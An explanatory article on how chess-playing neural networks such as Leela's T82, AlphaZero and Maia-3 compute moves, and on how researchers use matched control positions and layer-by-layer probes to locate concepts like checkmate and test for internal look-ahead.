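# Locating tactical concepts such as checkmate in game-playing neural networks, and testing whether the networks search internally

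## How a chess network turns a position into a move

A chess-playing neural network takes a description of the board as input, performs a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and returns a probability for every legal move. Its developers supply the rules of the game and the form of the calculation. Training on millions of positions sets the network's parameters, the tens of millions of numbers used in the calculation. Strong networks routinely find checkmates and other tactics, although their code contains no reference to them. Researchers who want to know how a network handles a tactic therefore have to examine the numbers it computes between input and output.

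Chess suits this research because its tactical concepts have exact definitions (checkmate is an attack on the king that no legal move can answer) and a conventional chess engine can verify which move was right. Most of the evidence comes from three systems: AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in 2017; Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that re-creates AlphaZero's method; and Maia-3, a University of Toronto model that predicts the moves of human players. Researchers have asked how deep in such a network a concept like checkmate first appears, and whether the network works out future moves before it chooses the current one. Both questions require some knowledge of how the network turns a position into a move.

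### One board through Leela

In this example, White has a king on g1, a knight on e5 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on h8, a rook on d8 and pawns on c6, g7 and h7. (Letters name the columns, and numbers name the rows, counted from White's side.) It is White's turn, and the best move is knight to f7, which attacks both the king and the rook. Chess players call this a fork. The king has to move to g8, its only escape, and the knight then takes the rook. White could instead win a pawn immediately with knight takes c6, but Black's rook would then move to d1 and give checkmate, because White's own pawns block the king's escape.

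Most of the research uses the Leela network T82-768x15x24h, or T82. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) chose it for *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* because it was the strongest officially supported Leela model when their project began. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes its parts most fully. The two papers give different sizes for the network, 109 million and about 95 million parameters, but the difference does not affect their experiments.

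T82 is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer processes a list of items, called tokens, in parallel and passes information between them. T82's tokens are the 64 squares of the board, rather than the pieces of words that a language model uses.

Each square enters the network as 112 numbers. Twelve record which piece, if any, stands on the square, one for each type of piece on each side, and a thirteenth marks whether the position has occurred before. The same thirteen follow for each of the seven preceding positions of the game. The last eight hold castling rights, the side to move, a counter for the fifty-move rule and two constants left over from older designs. The network also receives 64 fixed numbers per square that encode which other squares some chess piece could reach from it in one move. A learned transformation turns these 176 numbers into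 768, so the board becomes a grid of 64 × 768 numbers. The row for e5 initially records that the side to move has a knight there.

The two studies use slightly different networks. Jenner and colleagues retrained theirs a little so that it no longer depended on the preceding positions, because the altered boards in their experiments have no game history. Sandmann and colleagues kept the original for most of their work and replayed each puzzle's source game to supply the history.

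The grid then passes through 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. Every layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step. Attention is the step that moves information between squares. Each layer has 24 attention heads, small units that work side by side, and each head computes a weight for every pair of squares:

$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{32}} + b_{ij}\right)$$

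Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of 32 numbers that the head derives from squares $i$ and $j$, and the dot multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. Smolgen, a module specific to Leela, computes the term $b_{ij}$ from a compressed summary of the whole board. The softmax, a function explained below, makes the weights for square $i$ positive and sum to 1. Square $i$ then receives information from all 64 squares, mixed in proportion to these weights. The numbers for f7 can reflect that a knight there would attack both h8 and d8 only if attention brings in what stands on those two squares.

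The feed-forward step processes each square separately. It expands the square's 768 numbers to 1,024, applies a simple nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 768, using the same parameters for every square.

Neither step overwrites what was there. Each adds its output to a running vector of 768 numbers per square, the residual stream, and a normalisation (LN) then brings the sum back to a standard scale:

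$$h' = \mathrm{LN}\big(\alpha h + \mathrm{Attention}(h)\big), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{LN}\big(\alpha h' + \mathrm{FeedForward}(h')\big)$$

The constant $\alpha$, about 2.34, gives the existing content more weight than each new contribution. A layer's activations are the numbers in the residual stream after that layer, and most of the methods for locating a concept start from them.

After layer 14 the policy head turns the activations into moves. It computes two new vectors for every square, a source vector $s_i$ for the square as a place to move from and a target vector $t_j$ for the square as a place to move to. The raw score of a move, its logit, is their dot product:

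$$z_{i \to j} = s_i \cdot t_j = \sum_{k=1}^{768} s_{i,k}\, t_{j,k}$$

The logit of knight to f7 is therefore $s_{e5} \cdot t_{f7}$. (Pawn promotions require some extra computation.) Later experiments use the fact that this logit depends only on the final activations at e5 and f7. Anything the network has computed about the rook on d8 can affect the logit only if it reaches one of those two squares by the final layer.

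There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 such logits, and most belong to moves that the rules forbid. The policy head sets those to minus infinity, which leaves 16 in the example position, and the softmax converts the rest into probabilities:

$$p(m) = \frac{e^{z_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{z_{m'}}}$$

If a position had only three legal moves, with logits 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. This distribution over legal moves is the policy. A program that plays from the network alone usually takes the move with the highest probability.

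A separate value head takes the same final activations as input. It reduces each square to 32 numbers, joins them into one list of 2,048 and uses the list to compute the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for the side to move. The value applies to the position as a whole and does not rank the possible moves. T82 also has a third head, which estimates how long the game will last.

### AlphaZero and Maia-3

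AlphaZero's network has the same two main outputs but a different body. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a convolutional network of 20 blocks, each holding 256 numbers per square, or 16,384 for the board. Each convolution in these blocks computes a square's new numbers from those of the square itself and its eight neighbours. Each block has two convolutions, so information travels at most two squares per block. The black rook on d8 is seven squares from d1, where it threatens mate, so AlphaZero needs several blocks to connect the two squares, while T82 can connect them in one attention step. A concept that involves distant pieces may therefore appear late in AlphaZero partly because of the distance, so the depth at which a concept appears in one design does not carry over directly to the other.

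McGrath and colleagues number the input 0 and the blocks 1 to 20; if the blocks were counted from 0, they would run from 0 to 19. AlphaZero's policy head has 73 outputs for each starting square, one for each direction and distance a piece could travel, with separate outputs for knight jumps and the rarer promotions. Its value output is a single number, the expected result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

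Maia-3 has a similar architecture to T82, but its policy learns to predict the moves that people made in blitz (fast) games on the website Lichess. It belongs to a family of transformers that Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) present in *Chessformer*. It also uses squares as tokens and computes its logits from pairs of source and destination squares. The largest version has 79 million parameters, with 8 layers and 1,024 numbers per square. On a standard test set of 884,049 positions, its top move matches the human's 57.1 percent of the time.

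The user chooses whose play Maia-3 should predict. For a rating $k$ the network forms a vector of 128 numbers by mixing a learned "weak" vector with a learned "strong" one,

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000},$$

and attaches two of these, one for each player, to every square of the input. Ratings measure playing strength, from around 500 for weak players to around 3,000 for the strongest humans. A rating of 1,500 gives a mixture that is 70 percent "weak". The same board can therefore produce different policies at different ratings, and the policy has to be read accordingly. If Maia-3 gives a mating move little probability at a rating of 800, that may be a sound forecast of what such players do, whereas in Leela it would be a mistake.

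### Search outside the network

As complete engines, AlphaZero and Leela do not simply play the network's top move. They run Monte Carlo tree search, a separate program that calls the network on many positions. *AlphaViT* (2024) divides the procedure into four steps: select, expand and evaluate, back up, and play. To select, the program starts from the current position and walks down the tree of positions it has already examined. In each position it follows the move $m$ with the highest score, which Sandmann and colleagues give for Leela in a form equivalent to

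$$\text{score}(m) = Q_m + \frac{c\,P_m \sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{N_m + 1}.$$

$Q_m$ is the average value of the positions examined after move $m$, $P_m$ is the probability the policy gives the move, $N_m$ counts visits to it, $N_{\text{all}}$ counts visits to all moves from the same position, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. The rule favours moves that have turned out well and, among moves with few visits, those the policy rates highly. When the program reaches a position that has no evaluation, it runs the network on it once. It then passes the value back up the path, reversing the sign at each move because one side's gain is the other's loss. Checkmates and draws get their exact scores from the rules of chess. After many such walks, the program plays the move with the most visits.

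In the example, an early walk might well try knight takes c6. Once later walks continue with rook to d1, which the rules score as a loss for White, the average for the capture falls and the search shifts its visits to other moves. The network guides the search well enough that it can examine relatively few positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80 thousand positions per second in its match against the conventional engine Stockfish, which examined 70 million per second and did not win a game.

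Search also supplies the training target. AlphaZero plays against itself, with 800 simulations (walks down the tree) for each move, and the share of visits that each move received becomes the distribution $\pi$ that the policy $p$ should match. With $r$ for the result of the game and $v$ for the predicted value, training minimises

$$\ell = (r - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

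where the last term keeps the parameters $\theta$ small. If 700 of the 800 visits went to knight to f7, its target probability would be 0.875. Visit counts can teach the policy something new because search concentrates them on the moves with the highest values. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) adds the condition that the value estimates must be accurate enough.

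Leela's policy has the same kind of training target. According to Jenner and colleagues, T82 learned from searches guided by an earlier Leela network. It was therefore trained to predict, in a single pass, the result of a search that uses many passes, and a good move from it may be good because of search that took place during training.

The experiments on T82's internal workings run the network without this machinery. It remains a strong player, though published ratings vary. Jenner and colleagues cite a Lichess account that plays from the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network and has reached more than 2,600 in blitz and rapid games. Sandmann and colleagues put T82 itself on Lichess and recorded 2,099 in blitz and 2,237 in rapid. Their program sampled its first five moves from the policy and played only against other programs, which may explain some of the gap.

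A program can also run the network on the position after each legal move and play the move with the best value. Monroe and colleagues tested both the policy and value methods with a later Leela network of 191 million parameters and measured ratings of 2,374 ± 37 for the policy and 2,466 ± 36 for the value. They class both as play without search because neither involves a tree. But the value method calls the network about twenty times per move and compares the results outside it, so it is an external search one move deep and is not evidence of anything that happens within one pass.

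### Where a concept appears, and how the move comes about

Without external search, the network computes its move in a single pass through 15 layers. Researchers can ask at which layer the activations first encode that White has a fork or that Black threatens mate. They can also ask what kind of calculation raises the logit of knight to f7 above those of the other fifteen moves. Answering the first question does not answer the second, because a layer might represent the fork without affecting the move, and a network might use the capture on d8 in its calculation without representing "fork" as a category.

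At least three kinds of calculation would put knight to f7 on top.

*Pattern recognition* means preferring some moves over others based directly on features of the current board. Suppose a white knight can reach f7, no black piece guards f7, and Black's king and a rook are each a knight's move away from it. A network that has learned to favour moves with this geometry will pick the fork without representing any later move. Jenner and colleagues use knight forks as an example of such a heuristic.

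*Look-ahead* means using internal representations of future moves, along even a single line of play, to choose the present move. In the example, the line is knight to f7, king to g8, knight takes rook on d8, so the capture is the 3rd move if each player's turn counts as one. A network that looks ahead represents this capture while the knight is still on e5, and that representation is at least part of the reason knight to f7 gets a high logit.

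*Internal search* also requires the network to generate several lines, evaluate them and compare the evaluations, all within its own computation. It would calculate that the fork wins a rook and that knight takes c6 allows mate by rook to d1, then choose the fork because its outcome is better.

Pattern recognition is a broad category that can include spotting a threat of checkmate. Suppose Black's rook has a clear path to d1, White can neither capture it there nor block the check, and the pawns on f2, g2 and h2 prevent White's king from escaping. These facts about the current position add up to a threat of mate in one. A network could learn to recognise this combination, and to give a lower score to any white move that leaves it in place, without representing the position after the rook has moved. Finding a mate in one is therefore weak evidence of look-ahead, and longer tactics make better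 tests.

T82 runs each layer only once, so any internal search must fit into 15 rounds of exchange between squares, whereas an external search can call the network repeatedly until time runs out. Each layer updates all 64 squares at once, which allows some parallel work but leaves very little room for a long chain of dependent steps. Jenner and colleagues report evidence that T82 does look ahead in difficult puzzles, but they examined one line of play at a time and did not test whether the network compares several.

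## Defining the concept and choosing the test positions

To find the layer where checkmate appears, a researcher needs a rule for deciding whether checkmate is present on any given board. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function of the network's input, $c: \mathbb{R}^{d_0} \to \mathbb{R}$, where $d_0$ is the number of input values. For a yes-or-no concept, the function returns 1 or 0, and a program can compute it from the board without using the network. The word "checkmate" can refer to at least five such functions, which often return different values for the same board.

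### Five meanings of checkmate

| Concept | Rule | Does a policy network receive such boards? |
|---|---|---|
| The position is mate | The side to move is in check and has no legal move | No |
| This move mates | After the move, the opponent is in check and has no legal move | Yes, before the move |
| A mate in one exists | At least one legal move mates | Yes |
| The opponent threatens mate | If the side to move could pass, the opponent would have a mate in one | Yes |
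| A forced mate in n exists | The side to move can mate within n of its own moves, whatever the replies | Yes |

A policy network is never used to choose a move in a finished mate. The mated side has no legal move, so masking illegal moves would set every logit to minus infinity and the softmax would divide zero by zero. Training also excludes these positions, because every policy target is a move or a distribution over moves. For these networks, then, checkmate is always at least one move away. A data set that takes every position from complete games will include some finished mates, which researchers should remove before measuring activations.

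McGrath and colleagues use the fourth rule and call it has_mate_threat. In the position with White's knight on e5 and Black's rook on d8, the rule returns 1 because Black would mate on d1 if White could pass. The third rule returns 0 because White has no mate in one. The fourth rule fails when the side to move is already in check, because the opponent could take the king after a pass. A labelling program has to exclude those positions or give them a fixed value.

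The last rule is recursive. Let $L(x)$ be the set of legal moves in position $x$, and let $xm$ be the position after move $m$. With $M_0(x) = 0$ for every position,

$$M_n(x) = 1 \iff \exists\, m \in L(x):\ \text{mated}(xm)\ \text{ or }\ \Big[L(xm) \neq \varnothing\ \text{ and }\ M_{n-1}(xmr) = 1\ \text{ for all } r \in L(xm)\Big].$$

The requirement that $L(xm)$ is not empty rules out stalemate, a draw in which the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. The computation needed to label a position grows quickly with $n$. At 20 legal moves per position, the figure Monroe and colleagues use as a conservative average, checking every line means examining 8,000 final positions for a mate in two and 3.2 million for a mate in three. Researchers therefore usually take long mates from a chess engine or a puzzle collection.

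*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) uses Lichess puzzles that have a single winning move and a recorded principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides. Puzzles are labelled M if the principal variation contains a checkmate and N if it doesn't. A three-move puzzle labelled M is a mate in two, since the opponent makes the middle move. Some of Leela's attention heads behave differently on M and N puzzles, so averaging over both groups can hide an effect that exists in only one group.

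Some positions have several mates in one. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) counts a puzzle as solved if the network produces the principal variation or finds another move that mates immediately. This is a fair test of how well the network plays, but it measures whether any mating move ranked first, not a particular one. If an experiment tracks the logit of one mating move, that logit could be low at a layer where a different mate already ranks first. The experiment therefore needs either positions with only one mate in one or a combined score for all the mating moves.

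### The knight move to f2

This position comes from a human game. It is written in FEN, a standard one-line notation:

`6k1/1pq2ppp/p7/3p4/1P1Nn3/P2QPP2/1B4Pb/7K b - - 1 26`

FEN lists the rows from 8 down to 1, with capitals for White, lower case for Black and digits for runs of empty squares. The "b" means it is Black's move. White has a king on h1, a queen on d3, a knight on d4, a bishop on b2 and pawns on a3, b4, e3, f3 and g2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on c7, a knight on e4, a bishop on h2 and pawns on a6, b7, d5, f7, g7 and h7.

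Black plays the knight from e4 to f2, where it attacks d1, d3, e4, g4, h1 and h3. White's king stands on h1 and White's queen on d3, so the move is a fork and a check. White has no answer:

- The king cannot go to g1, because the bishop on h2 attacks that square.
- The king cannot go to g2, because White's own pawn is there.
- The king cannot take the bishop on h2, because Black's queen protects it along the open diagonal d6, e5, f4, g3.
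- No white piece can take the knight. From d3 the queen reaches e2 and f1 but not f2. The knight on d4 reaches e2 and f3, the bishop's diagonals miss f2, the pawns capture only up the board, and the king is two columns away.
- No piece can block a knight's check, since a knight jumps.

The move is checkmate. It is also a check, an attack on the queen, a knight move and the best move on the board. If its logit rises sharply at some layer, any of these properties could be the cause, and we cannot tell which from the logit alone. The threat rule returns 0 on this board because White would have no mate if Black passed.

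*Fork around and find out part 2* belongs to a series of posts on the smallest version of Maia-3, which has 5 million parameters. In it, Litman asks where in the network a knight fork becomes readable, with the rating set to 2,700. The test set consists of 500 forks from public Lichess games. In each, a legal knight move attacks the enemy king and queen at once, captures nothing and leaves the knight safe from immediate capture. These conditions remove some complications, such as the value of a captured piece and whether a trade favours either side.

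Litman's rule is about a move that creates a fork. It differs from McGrath and colleagues' rule for a knight fork, which is true if an unpinned knight *already* attacks two pieces from among the rooks, queen and king. Before the move to f2, McGrath and colleagues' rule returns 0 for Black, and it would return 1 only after the move, when the game is over. There is therefore no reason to expect to find both concepts in the same layer.

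Litman's conditions leave several things uncontrolled. Every move in the set is a knight move and, because one of the targets is the king, every move gives check. Most are also the best move, since they win a queen. People played these forks in real games, so the set favours forks that people notice, and Maia-3 learned to predict such choices. The conditions also allow checkmates. A player can answer a check by moving the king, capturing the attacker or blocking the line. A knight's check cannot be blocked, and the filter excludes forks where the knight can be captured, so the fork is checkmate whenever the king has no safe square, as on h1 here.

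### Matched controls

A control position should differ from the original in the property under study and in as little else as possible. Litman's simplest control removes the enemy queen and keeps the same knight move, which then gives check without attacking a queen. In the example, the move is still checkmate because White's queen did not help confine the king, so the control removes the fork but keeps the strongest reason to play the move.

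Another control moves the enemy king so that the knight attacks only the queen. The new square must leave the position legal, and the king must not guard the knight's landing square or end up in check after the move, including a check from a piece that the knight uncovers. Together with boards that have neither property, this gives four conditions and a simple contrast between the logits $z$ of the knight move:

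$$I = z_{\text{both}} - z_{\text{check only}} - z_{\text{queen attack only}} + z_{\text{neither}}$$

If the effects of check and queen attack on the logit simply add, $I$ is zero. A positive $I$ means that the two together raise the logit by more than the sum of their separate effects. Only differences between logits on the same board affect the policy, so a researcher should subtract each board's average logit over its legal moves before computing $I$.

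To study checkmate, the design needs mate as a third property. Mate requires check, so six of the eight combinations are possible, and small edits to the example produce all of them:

| Board | Nf2 gives check | Nf2 mates | Nf2 attacks the queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | yes |
| White's queen removed | yes | yes | no |
| White's g2 pawn removed | yes | no | yes |
| Queen and g2 pawn removed | yes | no | no |
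| White's king on a2 | no | no | yes |
| King on a2, queen removed | no | no | no |

The most useful comparison for checkmate is between the original position and the same position without the g2 pawn. The knight still forks king and queen, but the king can now move to g2, so Black wins the queen instead of giving checkmate. If a measure of "mate" gives the same result for both positions, it is responding to the check, the fork or the knight move.

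Removing a pawn also changes other things, such as the material count and the shelter around the king. A probe trained on many such pairs might learn that a missing pawn near the king means "no mate". Sham edits, which leave the mate intact, guard against this. For example, Nf2 is still mate after White's a3 pawn is removed. Across the data set, sham edits and edits that break a mate should remove similar pieces at similar distances from the king.

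Some edits also change whether the move is best. After Litman deleted the queens, the network's policy still ranked the knight move first in only 172 of the 500 positions. A difference between the two sets of boards could therefore come from the lost queen attack or from the move's lower rank. Moving the king can change the rank too. A researcher can keep only the pairs where a chess engine still ranks the move first, but the resulting set is smaller and less typical.

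Cruz instead alters boards to make the original best move wrong, either by shifting a piece slightly or by removing a non-essential one. In the example, placing White's bishop on e1 instead of b2 would do this, because the bishop could then capture the knight on f2. Such a pair suits an experiment that transfers activations from one board to the other, but it would be ambiguous as a test for mate, because the edit changes both whether there is mate and how good the move is.

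An edited board has no real history, but Maia-3 receives the seven preceding positions as well as the current one. Keeping the original game's history could make a piece vanish between two positions in a way that never happens in a real game. Monroe and colleagues fill missing history with copies of the earliest position available, and in 5 percent of training cases they hid a random amount of history so that the network would also learn from such inputs. Copies of the edited board can therefore fill its history slots. The unedited board's history must also be replaced with copies of that board, or the two boards will differ in their history as well as in the edit.

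Some controls don't require editing the position. In the example, Black can also play the knight to g3, which gives check but isn't mate. On g3 the knight blocks the diagonal between Black's queen and the bishop on h2, so White's king can take the bishop. This move and the mate both start from e4 on the same board, so the network computes their logits from the same activations. In Leela and Maia-3 they also share the source vector for e4, so only the target vectors for f2 and g3 distinguish the mate from the ordinary check.

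Litman also tracks the second-best move in each position. If that move rose at the same layer as the fork, the network might settle on good moves in general at that layer. But the second-best move can be of any type and is often much weaker than a fork that wins a queen, so this control doesn't rule out effects specific to knight moves or to checks. Testing for those effects requires knight moves that are best without forking anything, and forks by other pieces.

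*Fork around and find out part 3*, the last post in the series, adds both. It compares pawn forks of king and queen with knight forks, and it collects "hollow" attacks, in which a knight attacks a piece that is defended or can move away. It also sorts knight moves into four groups. A good move is the network's first choice, while a bad move has at least ten moves ranked above it and a probability of at most 2 percent. An attacking move creates a new threat against a piece that is undefended or worth more than the knight, and a quiet move creates no new attack. The post leaves out captures, promotions, checks and blunders. Based on these comparisons, it withdraws the earlier interpretation of one attention head as a fork detector.

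One weakness of these labels is that they define good moves by the network's own policy. A component that raises a move to the top of the policy will therefore tend to support good moves, whatever it responds to on the board. Labels from an engine's evaluation would be independent of the network and, for Maia-3, would also separate strong moves from popular ones.

### Keeping games together

A probe's test results can also mislead if its training and test positions come from the same games. Neighbouring positions in a game share nearly all their pieces, so if one is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the probe can succeed by recognising the game. For the same reason, DeepMind used at most 30 positions per game on average when training AlphaZero.

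For their probes, McGrath and colleagues took 100,000 games from the ChessBase archive, removed duplicate positions, and drew training and test sets from the remaining positions without keeping each game's positions together. With 100,000 training positions, the average game supplies one, so a test position has roughly a 63 percent chance of sharing its game with at least one of them ($1 - 1/e$, if games are equally long). Most of these pairs will be many moves apart, and the resulting error is probably small for common concepts. The risk is greater for rare concepts, because a mate in one that both players overlook can stay available for several turns, and each turn adds another nearly identical positive example. Assigning each game entirely to the training set or the test set keeps these near-copies from being split between the two, as long as every edited board goes in the same set as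 its original.

McGrath and colleagues also balanced each yes-or-no concept with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so a probe that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent. The two groups can still differ in other ways. Positions with a mate threat may more often have a queen near the enemy king, for example, and a probe could do well on new games by using the queen's location. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe cannot distinguish a concept from something that reliably accompanies it, and that the rules of chess link some concepts. For a mating move, the informative negative examples are checks that almost mate.

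### The least depth an architecture needs

Each of AlphaZero's 3 × 3 convolutions carries information only one square, which sets a minimum depth for any concept that involves distant pieces. After $n$ convolutions, a square's numbers can depend only on squares within $n$ king steps, where the distance between two squares is the larger of their differences in columns and rows:

$$d = \max\big(|\Delta\text{column}|,\ |\Delta\text{row}|\big) \le n$$

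Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on a1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and Black has a king on g8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White mates by moving the rook from a1 to a8. The rook attacks the whole back row, Black's own pawns block the king's other squares, and Black has no piece that can block the check.

AlphaZero's policy head encodes this move at its starting square, as "seven squares up from a1". Black's king on g8 is six columns and seven rows from a1, so the activations at a1 cannot depend on the king's position until seven convolutions have run. With two convolutions per block, this takes four blocks, numbered 0 to 3. McGrath and colleagues found a pattern in the first block that marks diagonal moves of up to three squares, one square farther than two convolutions can reach. This suggests that the first block has an extra convolution to process the input, which would lower the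 minimum to three blocks.

A step-by-step calculation would take longer. One signal could travel up the a-file from the rook, checking that each square is empty, while another travels along the back row from the king. They would meet on a8 after seven convolutions. The result would then need seven more to return to a1, for a total of 14, or seven blocks. AlphaZero's 20 blocks are enough for this, but a mate of this kind may still appear well after the minimum depth without any search.

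The minimum is lower if the information only has to be present somewhere on the board. No square is more than four king steps from d4, so after four convolutions the activations at d4 can depend on every piece. McGrath and colleagues' probes take the activations of all 64 squares as input, which lowers the minimum further. Such a probe can add evidence of an open file from one square to evidence of a trapped king from another, so it can identify the mate before the activations at any single square reflect both.

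In T82, the first attention step can bring the contents of a1, g8 and the squares between to a8 all at once, and the feed-forward step that follows can combine them. Through Smolgen, the attention weights can already depend on the whole board, and Maia-3 has an equivalent module. The distance between the pieces therefore requires at least one layer, layer 0, for any mate. One layer may not be enough in practice, because each head passes on only a weighted mixture of the contents it attends to, and the mate depends on 11 empty squares as well as on the pieces. Even so, distance cannot explain why a rook mate would become readable only at layer 8 of a transformer.

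These limits affect the choice of test positions. In the Nf2 example, the white king, the g2 pawn, the black bishop and the black queen are all within three king steps of the knight's starting square, e4. A convolutional network could connect them in two blocks, whereas the rook mate needs three or four. McGrath and colleagues expect the same effect for captures of the queen. Only captures by nearby pieces can be read from the earliest layers, and longer captures become readable in later ones. Average accuracy may therefore rise gradually because it combines different distances, with accuracy for each distance rising sharply at its own layer. Reporting results separately by distance would show this, and the mates and non-mates in a test set should have similar distances.

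The minimum depth also helps identify false positives. If the activations at a single square predict a piece too far away to affect them at that depth, the prediction must rely on something that tends to accompany the piece. McGrath and colleagues show such a case in AlphaZero's first block, where one activation at e4 responds to a row of pawns on d3, e3 and f3 and also correlates with rooks on a1 and a8. That pawn formation occurs mainly in certain openings, when the rooks are still in their corners.

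## Training a probe on each layer

A researcher can use labelled positions to test how well a simple formula, called a probe, recovers the label from the activations of a single layer. The probe is trained separately and has no influence on the network's moves. If probes for mate threats fail after layer 2 and succeed after layer 6, the layers in between have made the threat easier for a probe to detect.

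### Fitting the probes

1. Label a large set of positions with the concept's rule and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
2. Run the network once on each position, and store the input and the activations after every layer. The network's own parameters stay fixed.
3. Fit a new probe to the training set for each layer.
4. Score each probe on the test set.
5. Plot the scores against depth.

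For a yes-or-no concept, the usual probe is a logistic regression. Let $h_n$ be the list of activations at one layer for position $n$, and let $c_n$ be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$g(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Take a probe with only two activations, weights of 2 and −1, and $b = -0.5$. If the activations are 1.2 and 0.4, the sum is 1.5, and the probe gives an 82 percent probability that the concept is present. Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise a loss such as

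$$\mathcal{L}(w,b) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[c_n \log g(h_n) + (1-c_n)\log\big(1-g(h_n)\big)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is large when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong answer. The second sums the absolute values of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Without this penalty, the probe could fit chance patterns in the training set, because one AlphaZero block supplies 16,384 activations and one T82 layer supplies 49,152. The validation set determines $\lambda$. For a numerical concept, such as the difference in pawns, the probe omits $\sigma$ and is trained to minimise the squared error instead.

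A researcher also has to choose which activations to give the probe. A probe on the whole board tests whether the information is present anywhere. A probe on a single square is a stricter test, and it can be more relevant to the move because T82's policy head computes each move's logit from just two squares.

### Scoring a rare concept

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor score for a rare concept. Suppose that 2 percent of positions contain a mate in one, so that a test set of 10,000 has 200 of them. A probe that always answers "no" is right 98 percent of the time. Here it is beside two probes that do carry information:

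| Probe | Mates found, of 200 | False alarms, of 9,800 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 50.0% | undefined |
| Cautious | 100 | 20 | 98.8% | 74.9% | 83% |
| Sensitive | 190 | 490 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 28% |

The sensitive probe has the lowest accuracy, although it finds 95 percent of the mates. The first two probes have nearly the same accuracy, so a layer at which half the mates became readable would raise the plotted accuracy by only 0.8 points. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on positive and negative examples, corrects both problems. Balancing the test set, as McGrath and colleagues did, has the same effect.

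A probe trained on balanced data overstates the probability of a mate in an ordinary position, because mates are much rarer in real games than in its training data. The last column shows precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right. At the real rate of mates, nearly three quarters of the sensitive probe's "yes" answers are wrong. If the probe's probabilities are otherwise accurate, subtracting 3.9 from the sum inside $\sigma$ corrects for the 2 percent base rate.

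*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports both precision and recall (the share of true cases found) when testing what learned features in a chess network respond to. Precision was consistently high, even for rare tactical patterns, but recall was lower for some features because they covered only part of what the rule they were tested against described. A single accuracy figure would not have shown this difference.

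### What the probes found in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for 93 concepts taken from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8 and 116 that they programmed. The Stockfish concepts include material, mobility, king safety and the engine's total score for a position. The ones they programmed include forks, pins, check and mate threats.

They trained the probes on 100,000 positions, or on as few as 50,363 for the rarer yes-or-no concepts. The validation and test sets for numerical concepts held 30,000 positions each. Every version of the network faced the same test. For yes-or-no concepts they used a squared error in place of the logarithms above:

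$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\sigma(w\cdot h_n+b)-c_n\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1+\lambda|b|$$

They scored the two kinds of concept on comparable scales:

$$r^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_m \big(c_m-g(h_m)\big)^2}{\sum_m (c_m-\bar c)^2}, \qquad s = 2\times\text{accuracy}-1$$

For a numerical concept, $r^2$ is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if the probe does no better than always predicting the average value $\bar c$. For a yes-or-no concept on balanced data, $s$ is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy, so 95 percent accuracy gives 0.9.

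McGrath and colleagues repeated this for versions of the network saved during a training run of one million steps. For each concept, they plotted the probe's score as a surface over network depth and training time, and called the results "what-when-where plots". For many concepts, the score stays low until about 32,000 steps. After that, it climbs steeply over the early blocks and levels off after about ten of the 20. The probe for Stockfish's total score follows this pattern, with $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten blocks from 64,000 steps onward. A second training run from a different random start gave similar plots.

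In the trained network, the scores for the two concepts closest to checkmate rise differently. The score for "the side to move is in check" climbs over the initial blocks, while the score for a mate threat keeps rising throughout the network. A mate threat plausibly takes more processing because it involves more squares than a check does, and the escape squares matter as well as the attacker.

In their 2021 preprint, McGrath and colleagues concluded from the mate-threat curve that training had built "at least a single-move lookahead" into the network. In the 2022 journal version, they wrote more cautiously that "some one-step planning is arguably encoded". The curve supports at most the weaker claim, because pattern recognition can also find a threat of mate in one, and a probe does not show which calculation produced the answer.

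The penalty on the weights could also explain the late rise. Suppose an early block uses a separate number for each square to mark where mate is threatened, and a later block combines these into a single number for the whole board. Both blocks show whether mate is threatened, but a probe needs up to 64 weights to read this from the early block, and each weight adds to the penalty. A sparse probe would then score better on the later block even though the network had worked out the threat earlier. McGrath and colleagues discuss this problem for a possible capture of the queen, where a sparse probe might keep weights only for the squares on which queens are most often lost.

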